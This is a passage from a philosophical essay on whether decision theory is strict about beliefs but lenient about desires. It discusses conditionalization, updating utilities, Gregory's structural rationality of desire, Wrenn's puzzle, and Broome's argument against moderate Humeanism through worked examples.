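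That function need not be her own credence function. Desires of 6.5 and 5 would suit someone with credence 0.5 in rain, but the woman's credence is 0.3, for which the expected utilities are 6.7 and 7. To fault her for this mismatch, Williams needs the additional premise that the weights guiding an ideally coherent person's practical reasoning are her credences. He also considers adding the error in her beliefs to the error in her desires and requiring her to avoid domination on the total. But that total would depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying all her utilities by 10 would change nothing about her, but it would multiply the error in her desires by 100 and leave the error in her beliefs the same.

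Williams's argument does not apply to the woman who prefers ruin to a scratch on her finger, because her intrinsic desires set the target for her instrumental ones. If she wants to sign away her house to protect her finger, that instrumental desire is apt. Williams notes that a hedonist could replace the woman's utilities with the amount of pleasure and pain in each outcome, and by that standard her desires would presumably be far from apt. But he says that this argument, which depends on hedonism, would support coherently pursuing what the hedonist takes to be valuable, rather than coherence itself. Goodness is the obvious general candidate to play the role for desires that truth plays for beliefs, but expected utility theory contains no standard of goodness.

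### Responding to a forecast

The woman with the umbrella has credence 0.3 in rain. She thinks a certain forecaster predicts rain on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry days. These figures are the likelihoods of the forecast. Her credence that he will predict rain and be right is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and her credence that he will predict rain and be wrong is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Her credence that he will predict rain is the sum of these, 0.38.

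He predicts rain. Her credence in rain should rise by conditionalization to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. At that credence, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of about 6.37 and leaving it about 3.68, so she should take it.

One reason to conditionalize is that otherwise she can lose money on bets she considers fair, whatever the forecaster says. Suppose that before the forecast she plans to raise her credence in rain only to 0.5 if the forecaster predicts rain. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her two bets at prices that are fair by her current credences. The first costs $63.16 and pays $100 if it rains, but is refunded if the forecaster does not predict rain. The second costs $5 and pays $13.16 if the forecaster predicts rain. If the forecaster predicts rain, her credence rises only to 0.5, so she sells the first bet back for $50. She loses $13.16 on that bet and makes $8.16 on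 the second, a net loss of $5. If the forecaster does not predict rain, she gets her $63.16 back but loses the $5 she paid for the second bet.

There is also an argument from accuracy. We can use her credences before the forecast to calculate how accurate she should expect to be under different plans.

| Plan | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Keep credence 0.3 whatever the forecaster says | 0.42 |
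| Move to 0.8 if he predicts rain and to 0.2 if he does not | 0.32 |
| Conditionalize, moving to about 0.63 or about 0.10 | 0.29 |

If she moves to 0.8 because the forecaster is right 80 per cent of the time, she ignores her initial opinion that rain was unlikely. Greaves and Wallace (2006) showed in *Justifying conditionalization* that conditionalizing has the advantage in general, not just in this case. It has the greatest expected epistemic utility, which here means accuracy, when judged by the credences a person starts with.

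Their argument uses expected utility theory to judge plans for changing credences, so a rule for beliefs can depend on a disputed rule for preferences. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, note that many philosophers consider the theory too restrictive about risk, as the defenders of Allais's subjects do. They investigate which ways of revising beliefs the goal of accuracy would support without expected utility theory.

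Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, finds another assumption in four arguments for conditionalization, including the two above. In their standard forms, they all assume that a person's plan should specify exactly one response to each possible piece of evidence. His example is a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. She has credence 0.6 in Panama City and 0.2 in Pensacola, both in Florida. If she learns that it hit Florida, conditionalization requires credences of 0.75 and 0.25. But a looser plan might let her adopt either 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.8 and 0.2. Without the assumption, one of the four arguments cannot exclude such plans. The other three may or may not exclude them, depending on how we adapt the arguments to plans that leave room for choice.

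Pettigrew finds the assumption hard to motivate. Subjective Bayesians permit any starting credences that obey the probability axioms, so they must explain why a person may not also have some freedom in how she responds to evidence.

### Updating utilities instead

The woman with the umbrella could reach the same decision if she kept her credence in rain at 0.3 but multiplied the utility of each outcome by the likelihood of the forecast in that weather.

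| | Rain (credence 0.3) | Dry (credence 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 | 2.42 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 1.40 |

The umbrella again has the higher total because both methods multiply the old credence, the likelihood and the old utility. Conditionalization multiplies the credence by the likelihood and then divides by 0.38, her earlier credence that the forecaster would predict rain. Dividing 2.42 and 1.40 by 0.38 gives 6.37 and 3.68. Since both totals are divided by the same number, their order cannot change.

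In *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, Olav Benjamin Vassend (2021) argues that the formal theory allows a person to update her utilities and keep her probabilities fixed, and that there are good arguments for updating utilities as well as probabilities. He concludes that nothing justifies the usual practice of changing beliefs but not desires in response to evidence.

If credences and utilities are only a convenient summary of preferences, it is hard to see what could be wrong with updating the utilities in this way. But if utilities measure how strongly a person wants things, the update makes what she wants most depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. On the original scale, carrying an umbrella in the rain had utility 6 and a dry walk with free hands had utility 10. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 4.8 and 2, as if the forecast had made the woman prefer the rainy walk.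 But the zero of that scale was arbitrary, so we could have subtracted 10 from all her utilities, giving these outcomes −4 and 0. Multiplying by the likelihoods then gives −3.2 and 0, and the dry walk is still ahead. The advice about the umbrella is the same on both scales, but the order of the two outcomes is not. Credences do not have this problem, because their zero is not arbitrary.

Someone could avoid the difficulty by arguing for a natural zero, such as indifference, but would still have to explain why people who hear a forecast normally say they have changed their minds about the weather, rather than that they care less about what happens on dry days.

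The accuracy argument is a more direct reply. If a woman leaves her credence at 0.3 instead of conditionalizing, she can expect to be less accurate, however she adjusts her utilities. This reply depends on the idea that credences should be close to the truth, which is not part of the formula for expected utility. Vassend's puzzle therefore shows that the formula alone cannot justify treating beliefs and desires differently.

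### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

The same multiplication makes it hard to infer a person's beliefs from her choices. Before the forecast, the woman with the umbrella had credence 0.3 in rain, and the expected utilities were 6.7 for taking it and 7 for leaving it. Suppose a second woman has credence 0.5 in rain. Taking the umbrella has utility 3.6 for her in the rain and 9.8 in the dry, and leaving it has utility 0 in the rain and 14 in the dry. Her expected utilities are also 6.7 and 7, because she is more confident of rain but cares less about what happens in it. If we scale her utilities for every other outcome in the same way, the two women will assign the same expected utility to every option whose results depend on the weather.

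This is an example of state-dependent utility, where the utility of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. It is possible because of how the theory combines beliefs and desires. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* explains that Independence lets us value what happens in each possible world separately and then add up the results. Each world contributes a single number, a credence multiplied by a utility, so halving the credence and doubling the utility leaves the product the same.

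Savage obtained a single probability function by assuming, in effect, that an outcome is worth the same in every state. He could then find out which of two events a person considers more likely by asking which one she would rather have a prize depend on. Suppose she would rather receive an ice cream if the day is dry than if it is wet. She may think a dry day more likely, or she may enjoy ice cream more in the sunshine. A cash prize reduces this problem, but even if her choices between cash bets look perfectly regular, everything may still matter less to her in the rain.

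Jeffrey's theory has a similar gap, although it lets people have preferences about the weather itself. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in each of two possibilities, one with desirability 1 and the other with desirability −1. We can replace the credences with 0.75 and 0.25 and the desirabilities with 2/3 and −2. More generally, where the desirability of a proposition certain to be true is 0, we can set

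new Cr(p) = Cr(p) · (1 + Des(p)/2) and new Des(p) = Des(p) / (1 + Des(p)/2).

As long as every desirability is above −2, the new numbers obey Jeffrey's rules and rank all propositions in the same order as before. *Probability is real and value is complex* calls this "some wiggle room between probability vs preference" and suggests that it reflects how subjective probability really is.

To separate beliefs from desires, we need more than a person's preferences. We could ask her how likely she thinks rain is, or see what evidence changes her answer. Someone who thinks preferences are the only psychological facts cannot use these methods to find a hidden credence. On this view, it makes little sense to say that rationality is strict about credences and lenient about utilities, since different pairs of credences and utilities describe the same person equally well.

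### Permissive starting points

Subjective Bayesians allow a person to start out nearly certain of almost anything, so it may seem unfair to call expected utility theory strict about beliefs and lenient about desires. Suppose one person begins with credence 0.01 in rain and another with 0.9, and both trust the forecaster as much as the woman with the umbrella does. After he predicts rain, the first conditionalizes to about 0.04 and the second to about 0.97, and neither breaks a rule.

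But the evidence moves both credences in the same direction. If four more equally reliable, independent forecasters also predict rain, the sceptic's credence will reach about 0.91.

This convergence requires the two people to agree about how reliable the forecasters are. Someone could start with the opposite opinion, that a prediction of rain is four times as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one. If her initial credence in rain were 0.3, a forecast of rain would lower it to about 0.10. She still obeys probabilism and conditionalization, so the objection is right that those rules permit bizarre beliefs as well as bizarre desires.

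Some philosophers respond by adding more rules. One of the most widely accepted is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says roughly that if a person knows the chance of an event and has no special information about how it will turn out, her credence should equal that chance. The reason is again that credences should be accurate. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is 0.3 but has credence 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain. Using the known chances, her expected squared error is 1.14, compared with 0.42 if her credence in rain were 0.3.

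It is harder to say what someone who knows almost nothing should believe. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, describes his six-year-old godson following the 2020 US presidential election. The boy knew only the names of the three candidates, Joe, Donald and Jo. One natural rule would give each of them a credence of one third. But he might instead divide his credence equally between Joe winning and Joe losing, then split the second half equally between Donald and Jo, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Pettigrew once argued that the boy should divide his credence equally among the most specific possibilities he can distinguish. He now rejects that argument and thinks rationality permits a wide range of credences.

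His reason is that people can reasonably differ about epistemic risk. He takes the idea from William James, who thought that we have two goals, believing truths and avoiding errors, and that how we balance them is up to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version for outright belief. Suppose that two people have the same evidence and the same credence, 0.65, in a proposition, and differ only in how they value true and false beliefs. For the first, a true belief is worth 1 and a false belief is worth -2, so believing has a negative expected value and she should suspend judgement. For the second, the values are 2 and -3, so believing has a positive expected value and she should believe the proposition.

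The uniqueness thesis, at the other extreme, says that a body of evidence never permits more than one rational response. If it is true of credences, rationality restricts them far more than probabilism and conditionalization do. The expected utility formula can accommodate this view because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, its probabilities could be the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants rather than the ones a person actually has. The formula could likewise use the utilities she ought to have, but only if there are such utilities.

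The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who relies only on coherence. But even a very permissive Bayesian can rank starting credences by accuracy, while expected utility theory offers no comparable way to rank intrinsic desires.

### Changes in intrinsic desire

People's intrinsic desires change over their lives. Some apparent changes are really changes of belief, as in Hume's example of someone who stops wanting a fruit when he learns that it doesn't taste good. Economists have often tried to explain changes of preference this way, treating a person's basic tastes as fixed and letting her information vary.

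Not every change fits that description. Suppose the woman with the umbrella gradually stops minding the rain, so that getting soaked now has utility 5 for her instead of 0. In a model like Savage's, she has a new utility function. The theory includes rules for choosing with that function, but no rule for when she should acquire a new one. By contrast, if her credence in rain rose from 0.3 to 0.63 without her learning anything, she would violate conditionalization.

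Dietrich and List's reason-based theory describes such changes in more detail. They suppose that a person has a fixed ranking of the combinations of properties an option might have, but that only some properties motivate her at any time. If the woman starts to care about looking smart, this new motivating property may lead her to prefer a long black umbrella to a small folding one, even though she has learned nothing new about umbrellas. The theory explains how her preferences depend on her motivating reasons, but it doesn't by itself determine which reasons ought to motivate her.

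Could the arguments for conditionalization show that a change of taste is irrational? Suppose Ruth has a tin of coffee that she will not open until Christmas. She would pay a dollar today to swap it for tea, but she knows that next month her tastes will change and she will pay another dollar to swap back. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the same coffee and $2 less, which is the same kind of loss that the bookmaker inflicted on the woman who planned not to conditionalize. Yet most people would say that Ruth should have foreseen the second trade and declined the first, not that her change of taste was irrational. If they are right, a sure loss over time is not enough to show that it is irrational to change one's credences without evidence.

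Pettigrew discusses an argument that a person should conditionalize because her current credences lead her to expect better decisions if she does. This argument also has a counterpart for desires. After hearing the forecast, the woman whose utility for getting soaked rises to 5 will leave her umbrella at home, because leaving it now has an expected utility of 6.84 and taking it has one of 6.37. By her old utilities, leaving it has an expected utility of only 3.68, so her earlier self would have advised against the change. If that were a good reason never to change one's utilities, no one could rationally acquire a new taste.

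When each of two sets of credences implies that it is the better one to hold, the weather will show which was more accurate. The weather can't settle which of the woman's utilities are right if her old and new ones lead to different choices about the umbrella. It determines only whether she gets wet, and expected utility theory doesn't specify how much she should mind that.

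## A trip to a bad café and the coherence of desires with beliefs

A woman wants a pleasant cup of coffee and believes that a café called CoffeeWorld serves one, so she decides she wants to go there next week. Then a friend tells her that the coffee there is awful. She believes the friend but does not connect the remark with her plans. She says no when someone asks her whether CoffeeWorld's coffee is any good, but yes when someone asks her on another occasion whether she wants to go there next week.

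Alex Gregory uses this example in *Structural Rationality in Desire* (2025), where he argues that desires can be irrational because they fail to cohere with a person's other attitudes. The woman still wants to visit the café after giving up her false judgement. Hume blamed the judgement in cases like this, and expected the desire to end once the person gave it up. Her belief about the coffee is true and wanting pleasure is not odd, so the fault must lie in how her desire to visit fits with her beliefs and other desires.

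### The requirement to desire the means to one's ends

Gregory's main proposal is that rationality requires a person to desire M if she desires an end E and believes that M is a means to E. For example, someone who wants a beer and believes she can get one at the pub should want to go to the pub. He means *pro tanto* desires, which are desires for a thing in some respect and which other desires may outweigh. Utilities, by contrast, represent how much a person wants things on balance.

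The café visitor doesn't break this rule, because she no longer believes that the visit is a means to good coffee. To fault her, we also need the converse rule that a person who wants something only as a means should stop wanting it when she no longer believes it serves any of her ends.

The rule about means also seems to give the wrong result for people with bad ends. If a man wants to hurt himself and believes that jumping from a window would do it, it seems absurd to call him irrational for not wanting to jump. Gregory replies that the rule only forbids wanting an end, believing that something is a means to it, and not wanting the means, all together. The man can comply by ceasing to want to hurt himself. Taken alone, the rule would also let him comply by persuading himself that the fall would be harmless, but that belief would be irrational given the evidence about falls, whatever he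 wants.

Another objection is that the rule demands too many desires. A person whose fingernails are slightly too long may know that a chainsaw would shorten them, but she doesn't seem irrational for not wanting to use one. Beliefs raise the same problem, since nobody has to believe every consequence of what she already believes. We could limit the rule to desires that could affect what a person intends, but that would miss some cases. Suppose a woman learns that people are about to drag her to a dentist for an unnecessary extraction. She has no choice in the matter, but if she wants to avoid pain and doesn't want them to leave her alone, something is wrong with her desires.

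Gregory therefore applies the rule only when a person attends to the fact that M is a means to something she wants. If attention were instead part of the combination the rule forbids, she could comply just by thinking about something else.

The converse rule cannot have a similar condition. The café visitor has not noticed that her friend's remark bears on her plans, so a rule that applied only once she noticed would excuse her. There is some reason to treat the two rules differently, though, because forming every desire that one's ends support would fill the mind with useless desires, while dropping unsupported ones would not.

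Some means are immoral. A man who wants a larger house may realise that he could afford one if he killed his father for the inheritance. Gregory accepts that rationality then requires the man to have some desire for his father's death, but says this desire should be extremely weak compared with the man's desires not to do such things. Gregory compares this with the view that the man has a reason to kill his father, but one so heavily outweighed that it would be misleading to mention it.

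Other means defeat the purpose they were meant to serve. Suppose someone wants money only because she thinks it will make her happy, and she could earn a lot of it in a job that would make her miserable. The job is a means to money, but rationality surely does not require her to want it. Gregory's last revision is that the rule starts only from intrinsic desires:

When a person attends to the fact that M is a means to something she desires, rationality requires that if she intrinsically desires E and believes that M is a means to E, then she desires M.

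People often reason from one instrumental desire to another, as when someone uses her desire to make lasagne to decide what to buy. Reasoning this way saves time, but it is also how people end up sacrificing their happiness for money they wanted in order to be happy.

### Ending hunger by suicide

John Broome and Ralph Wedgwood offered a counterexample to any requirement of this kind. A hungry man wants his hunger to end and believes that killing himself would end it. It seems implausible that rationality requires him to want to kill himself.

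Gregory has several answers. The man may never think of suicide as a means of ending his hunger, in which case the rule does not apply. He could stop wanting to be rid of hunger and want to be full instead, which death would not achieve. His desire to be rid of hunger probably derives from an intrinsic desire for food, so the rule does not apply to it. And even if the rule did require a desire to die, his other desires would easily outweigh it.

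Pain is harder to explain away than hunger. Most people want a headache to stop for its own sake, and a person with a headache can attend to the fact that death would stop it. Gregory would have to say that her desire for death should be very weak. But he also finds it natural to think, though he leaves the question open, that the strength of an instrumental desire should be proportional to the strength of the intrinsic desire behind it, weighted by the person's credence that the means will work. Since death is certain to end a headache, she should by that measure want death as much as she wants relief, even if she has many stronger desires to stay alive. A better reply is that people want to live without pain, which death does not give them. But then the rule is only plausible if we describe people's ends carefully.

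### Whether instrumental desires are separate states of mind

Michael Smith, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, and Neil Sinhababu all hold that an instrumental desire is just an intrinsic desire together with a belief about means. On this view, wanting to visit CoffeeWorld is just wanting pleasure and believing that a visit would provide it. A requirement to form instrumental desires would then be confused, because there would be no further desire to form.

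Jeffrey's rule, which derives instrumental desires from credences and intrinsic desires, fits this picture. If the woman's credence that the coffee will be good falls, the desirability of a visit automatically falls too, so the model cannot represent an instrumental desire that fails to keep up with her beliefs.

Real people need time to work out what they want. In an earlier paper, *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, Gregory notes that someone may have to investigate and deliberate before she can say whether she wants to visit Tonga this summer. Smith allows for this by adding that the intrinsic desire and the belief must stand "in a suitable relation". A trader may want to sell more widgets and have all the information that implies he should change his website, but be too tired to put it together, and so not form the instrumental desire to change it.

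Gregory argues that a person can also have the desire without the underlying desires and beliefs that supposedly make it up. For example, a shopper can remember that she wants eggs, milk and honey without remembering what she wanted them for. Defenders of the reductive view could reply that her underlying desires and beliefs dispose her to think of those items in the shop. Gregory admits this is possible but considers it needlessly complicated. Similarly, we could say that people believe only the premises of their inferences, never the conclusions, but it is simpler to suppose that they store the conclusions too.

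The café is his main counterexample. If the desire to visit consisted partly in the belief that the coffee is good, it would have to vanish as soon as the woman believed her friend. Her desire could instead have become intrinsic, as when someone takes up ballet to impress a love interest and comes to value it for its own sake. But she would probably drop the desire at once if someone reminded her why she had wanted to go, which we would not expect of an intrinsic desire.

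Perhaps only an intention survives, since people tend not to reconsider their intentions. Gregory replies that he doubts anyone can intend to do what she has no desire to do. He also changes the example so that CoffeeWorld is in a distant country that the person never expects to visit. She has only ever daydreamed about going, and she may go on wishing she could after learning that the local tourist board invented the café's reputation.

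A defender of the reductive view could also reply that people sometimes hold conflicting beliefs that guide them in different situations, and that the woman may still believe the coffee is good whenever she thinks about next week. Her desire would then have its usual basis, and the fault would be in her beliefs, as Hume would have it. The example does not exclude this, because people who compartmentalise their beliefs also change their minds when someone puts the two questions together. But it would be strange to insist that every outdated desire rests on a hidden outdated belief, and the only motive for doing so seems to be to save the theory.

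### Why conflicting desires can be rational

Two desires can often conflict without being irrational. A person can reasonably want to go to the dentist for the sake of her teeth and also want not to go because it will hurt. But she cannot reasonably believe both that she has an appointment on Tuesday and that she doesn't.

In *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, Fink (2023) proposes that, roughly, attitudes are structurally irrational together when it is clear to the person who has them that they cannot all succeed. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and an intention only if the person carries it out, so contradictory beliefs or intentions cannot both succeed. If desires succeeded only when they were satisfied, the reluctant dental patient would be irrational too. But Fink gives a success condition only for comparative desires, not for simple ones like hers. Wanting A more than B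 succeeds only if A surpasses B in some evaluative respect.

In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett offer an explanation of why simple desires are different. They hold that a desire is fitting if and only if its object is good in some respect. No proposition is both true and false, but many things are both good and bad. Having a child can be good because it brings love and companionship, and not having one can be good because it preserves sleep and freedom. Someone who wanted only one of these would overlook something of value. But the two options cannot both be best, so the argument does not extend to judgements about which is better overall.

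A Humean can explain the difference without appealing to goodness. An unsatisfied desire is not a mistake, so having two desires that cannot both be satisfied need not involve a mistake. But an unfulfilled intention is not a mistake either, and contradictory intentions are still irrational. The Humean therefore has to add that an intention settles what a person will do, while a desire only inclines her towards it. That seems right, and it means we don't need Feldman and Hazlett's account of goodness to explain why conflicting desires are permissible. Their stronger claim, that someone without the conflict is missing something, still depends on that account.

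Desires on balance are another matter. In Jeffrey's theory, if we set the desirability of a proposition certain to be true at 0, then

Cr(p) · Des(p) + Cr(not-p) · Des(not-p) = 0.

If someone's credences in p and not-p are both above 0, p and not-p cannot both have positive desirability. If news of a pregnancy would be welcome on balance, news that there was none would be unwelcome. Frank Jackson used overall rankings to argue that some conflicts between desires are only apparent. On his view, a man who decides to mark logic exercises instead of drinking wine with dinner does not really want the wine. He prefers marking to drinking, though he would prefer an evening with wine to an otherwise identical evening without it.

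Feldman and Hazlett reply that people often have no such ranking. They call a person ambivalent if she wants both p and not-p and does not judge either to be better. Ambivalence can be reasonable when the options seem equally good, when their values seem impossible to compare, when the situation is too complicated to assess, or when choosing one would change the person's values. If she lacks a preference as well as a judgement, she violates completeness, but it would be odd to call her irrational for being undecided about whether to have children.

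### Beliefs about reasons, and intentions

Gregory proposes further requirements that link desires to two other kinds of attitude.

- If a person believes she has a reason to do something, she desires to do it.
- If she believes she ought to do something, she desires it more strongly than any available alternative.
- If she desires most strongly to do something and believes she can, she intends to do it.
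- If she desires most strongly to do something, believes she can, and believes that doing it excludes doing something else, she does not intend the other thing.

These principles need exceptions. For instance, it may be reasonable to put off forming an intention until nearer the time. But together they could explain a familiar rule about weakness of will, that people should intend to do what they believe they ought to do. Someone who believes she ought to see a doctor should want that most, and if she wants it most and thinks she can do it, she should intend to.

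Such requirements open some strange intrinsic desires to criticism. If the woman who prefers ruin to a scratch believes that she ought to keep her house, she should not want most of all to sign it away. Expected utility theory does not count her as irrational, because it includes no beliefs about what she ought to do. But if she also believes that she ought to protect her finger no matter what she loses, her attitudes are coherent again. Anyone who still thinks she is irrational must say that this belief is unreasonable or that her desire is wrong in itself.

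### Wrenn's puzzle about wanting what one believes to be false

Plausible requirements can also forbid too much when combined. In Wrenn's *A Puzzle about Desire*, an ideally rational person satisfies four principles. "Desire" here means wanting something wholeheartedly after considering everything relevant.

1. Awareness. If she believes something, she knows that she believes it.
2. Epistemic responsibility. For any proposition she considers, she desires that she believe it only if it is true.
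3. Conative consequence. If she desires that Q be true if P is, and she knows that P is true, then she desires that Q be true.
4. Consistency. She does not desire both that something be true and that it be false.

Sarah supports the New York Yankees baseball team. She believes they are losing and wants them not to be. By Awareness, she knows that she believes they are losing. By Epistemic responsibility, she wants to believe this only if it is true. Conative consequence then implies that she wants them to be losing, so that her belief will not be false. But she also wants them not to be losing, which violates Consistency. If the four principles are right, no ideally rational person wants anything she believes to be false. That would make it irrational to want a war to end while believing it continues.

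Direction of fit explains why this conclusion is unacceptable, since people should not have to adjust their desires to match the world. But Wrenn points out that direction of fit does not show which principle is wrong. Epistemic responsibility itself requires Sarah to want her beliefs to fit the world.

Numbers help to find the trouble. Suppose these are Sarah's utilities, with each false belief costing her 2.

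| | She believes they are losing | She believes they are not losing |
|---|---|---|
| The Yankees are losing | 2 | 0 |
| The Yankees are not losing | 8 | 10 |

Whatever the score, Sarah would rather be right about it. But if she believes that the team is losing, she would much rather be wrong (8) than right (2). Epistemic responsibility requires her to want, all things considered, not to hold that belief falsely, but she should hope that it is false. Wrenn defends the principle by arguing that a fully rational person is fully committed to having true beliefs. Yet Sarah can be committed to following the evidence and still hope that it has misled her.

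Christian Piller also rejects Epistemic responsibility. He proposes that people want to believe a proposition that interests them if it is true, and want not to believe contradictions. Wrenn objects that this proposal makes a false belief undesirable only because it involves ignorance or contradiction. Sarah's utilities avoid the objection because she counts being wrong as bad in itself.

Wrenn's own solution is that to desire something is to prefer a situation in which it holds to one in which it does not. Which situations count depends on the context. If we hold fixed that the Yankees are losing, Sarah prefers believing that they are losing to believing that they are not. When we ask whether she wants them to lose, the score is no longer fixed, and she prefers the situations in which they are not losing. She can therefore care about truth without wanting her team to lose. Wrenn considers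 this account promising but unfinished, partly because it is unclear whether the relevant situations are those that matter to Sarah or to the person describing her.

A version of the puzzle arises in decision theory without the four principles. Suppose the strength of a desire for P is Des(P) − Des(not-P). Calculating Des(not-P) requires credences conditional on not-P, which involve dividing by the credence in not-P. If someone is certain of P, that credence is zero, so Des(not-P) is undefined. David Lewis thought it rash to be certain of anything that could have been otherwise. Wrenn replies that a person in agony can be certain that she is in agony and still want not to be. To represent her desire, Wrenn uses a kind of conditional probability, due to Robert Stalnaker, that measures how likely she thinks each outcome would be if she were not in agony. It is defined even when her credence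 in not being in agony is zero, and otherwise equals the usual conditional probability.

### Nozick's further constraints

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick proposed 23 constraints on rational preferences. Some concern a person's attitudes to her own desires, as when she wants cake but wishes she didn't. Others concern the processes that led her to have those desires.

Nozick came close to judging a single preference by its object when he held that it is irrational to prefer being dead for no reason, because a person has to be alive to make rational choices. Someone could object that a person with no other preferences would have no use for the ability to choose, so her preference would not be irrational. If that is right, Nozick's constraint only protects what a person needs to pursue her other aims. A woman who accepts ruin to avoid a scratch on her finger would not violate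 it, even though ruin would leave her less able to get most of what she wants, because avoiding the scratch is a reason.

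## Maurice's holiday and the limits of consistency as a rule for preferences

A moderate Humean condemns some combinations of preferences but no single preference. Cyclic preferences should be the easiest combination for her to condemn, since few people defend them. But John Broome argues that she cannot condemn them without also judging single preferences, which would mean giving up Humeanism.

### The money pump

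The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, which Donald Davidson and two colleagues presented in 1955. Suppose Priya prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee, and would pay a cent to exchange any drink for one she prefers. She has a glass of milk. A trader gives her tea for the milk and a cent, then coffee for the tea and a cent, then milk for the coffee and a cent. She has her milk back and is three cents poorer. The trader can repeat this for as long as she has money.

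As Buchak explains, defenders of the argument treat this loss, like Owen's loss on his bets about rain, as a sign of an internal defect. Priya favours each of the three swaps but opposes the package, which consists only of those swaps.

Priya may be able to avoid the loss without changing her preferences. Suppose she knows that the trader will make these three offers in order and leave as soon as she refuses one. If she accepts the coffee, she will then swap it for milk. So when the trader offers coffee for her tea, she is choosing between tea and milk, and she prefers tea. She therefore buys the tea for one cent, refuses the coffee, and ends up with a drink she likes better than her milk. Johan Gustafsson has revised the argument, partly so that it applies to people who look ahead in this way.

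According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome thinks transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", so preferences must be transitive if they are judgements about what is better. This defence does not depend on trades. Larry Temkin disagrees, because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Speed may matter most when comparing cars A and B, safety when comparing B and C, and beauty when comparing A and C, so B could be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C. Broome would reply that if comparing a car with a different rival changes something about it that matters to the buyer, our description of the car left something out, and that otherwise her opinion of the car should stay the same.

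### Maurice's three choices

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome describes Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and he prefers home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering because staying home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, like Priya's, but his reasons make sense.

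Maurice can deny that his preferences form a cycle. Staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, so what staying home is like for him depends on what he turns down. If we count staying home instead of going to Rome and staying home instead of mountaineering as separate outcomes, he has four outcomes to rank, and we can assign them utilities that fit all his choices.

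| Choice | What he chooses | What he turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home instead of Rome (3) | Rome (2) |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome (2) | Mountaineering (1) |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering (1) | Home instead of mountaineering (0) |

Redescribing outcomes like this often seems right. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for his host. He takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But he takes a small apple over a large one, because taking the large one would be rude. The cycle disappears once we distinguish taking the large apple politely from taking it rudely.

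Redescription also gives Maurice an answer to the money pump. Suppose he has a ticket for a mountaineering trip, pays a trader $1 to change it for Rome, and pays another $1 to stay home. The trader then offers him mountaineering again for $1, and he accepts. He is $3 poorer and has the ticket he started with. But Maurice can say that the trader's last offer made staying home worse than it was when he paid for it. He spent the last dollar to escape an embarrassment the trader had created, and he could do this without being confused about what he wants.

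But Priya can do the same. She can distinguish coffee instead of tea from coffee instead of milk, and so on, which gives her six outcomes. If we assign utility 1 to the three outcomes she chooses and 0 to the three she turns down, she maximizes utility every time. This works for any set of choices between pairs, because each of the new outcomes appears in only one pair. So if we may always redescribe outcomes in this way, no set of choices between pairs can violate transitivity.

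### Redescribing Allais's choices

Redescription can also reconcile Allais's preferences with Independence. People who take the sure $2,400 in his first choice often explain that they would hate to win nothing after turning down a certain prize. In his second choice, neither option guarantees anything, so winning nothing would be easier to bear. We can treat winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 as a worse outcome than just winning nothing. Independence then no longer requires preferences in the two choices to match, because the choices differ on the losing ticket as well as on the 66 tickets that pay the same under both options.

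To see how much worse it would have to be, suppose that the utility of each prize equals its value in dollars. In the second choice, the 33% chance of $2,500 has an expected utility of 0.33 × 2,500 = 825, which is more than the 0.34 × 2,400 = 816 for the 34% chance of $2,400. In the first choice, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 = 2,409, plus 0.01 times the utility of winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400. The sure prize is better only if that utility is below −900, which means the disappointment has to be worse than losing $900.

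Some people may feel that way, but it isn't the only explanation. In both choices, the losing ticket would have won $2,400 if the person had chosen differently, so this explanation requires her to mind losing a certain prize much more than losing a likely or unlikely one. In Buchak's theory of risk, winning nothing is equally bad in both choices, but a person may care more about her chance of a prize dropping from 100 to 99 per cent than from 34 to 33 per cent. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues against Richard Pettigrew that expected utility theory cannot capture the preferences of people who think like this. If she is right about them, adding a disappointment to the outcome makes their preferences fit the theory by misdescribing what they care about.

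### Broome's argument against moderate Humeanism

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, describes two kinds of constraint that moderate Humeans accept. The first kind connects means with ends. If someone prefers one action's result to another's, and doesn't care about the actions themselves, it is irrational for her to prefer the action whose result she likes less. The second kind of constraint requires preferences to be consistent, which includes being transitive. Broome argues, roughly as follows, that a moderate Humean cannot keep the consistency constraints.

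1. If we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, and people may have any preferences between them, transitivity forbids nothing.
2. We could limit the distinctions by counting two outcomes as different only when something about them could justify preferring one to the other.
3. Or we could allow every distinction but require a person to be indifferent between two outcomes when no difference between them could justify a preference.
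4. Both rules imply that some single preferences are irrational, whatever else the person prefers.
5. A Humean cannot accept that any single preference is irrational.
6. So a moderate Humean must either let people choose in any pattern they like, as an extreme Humean does, or stop being a Humean.

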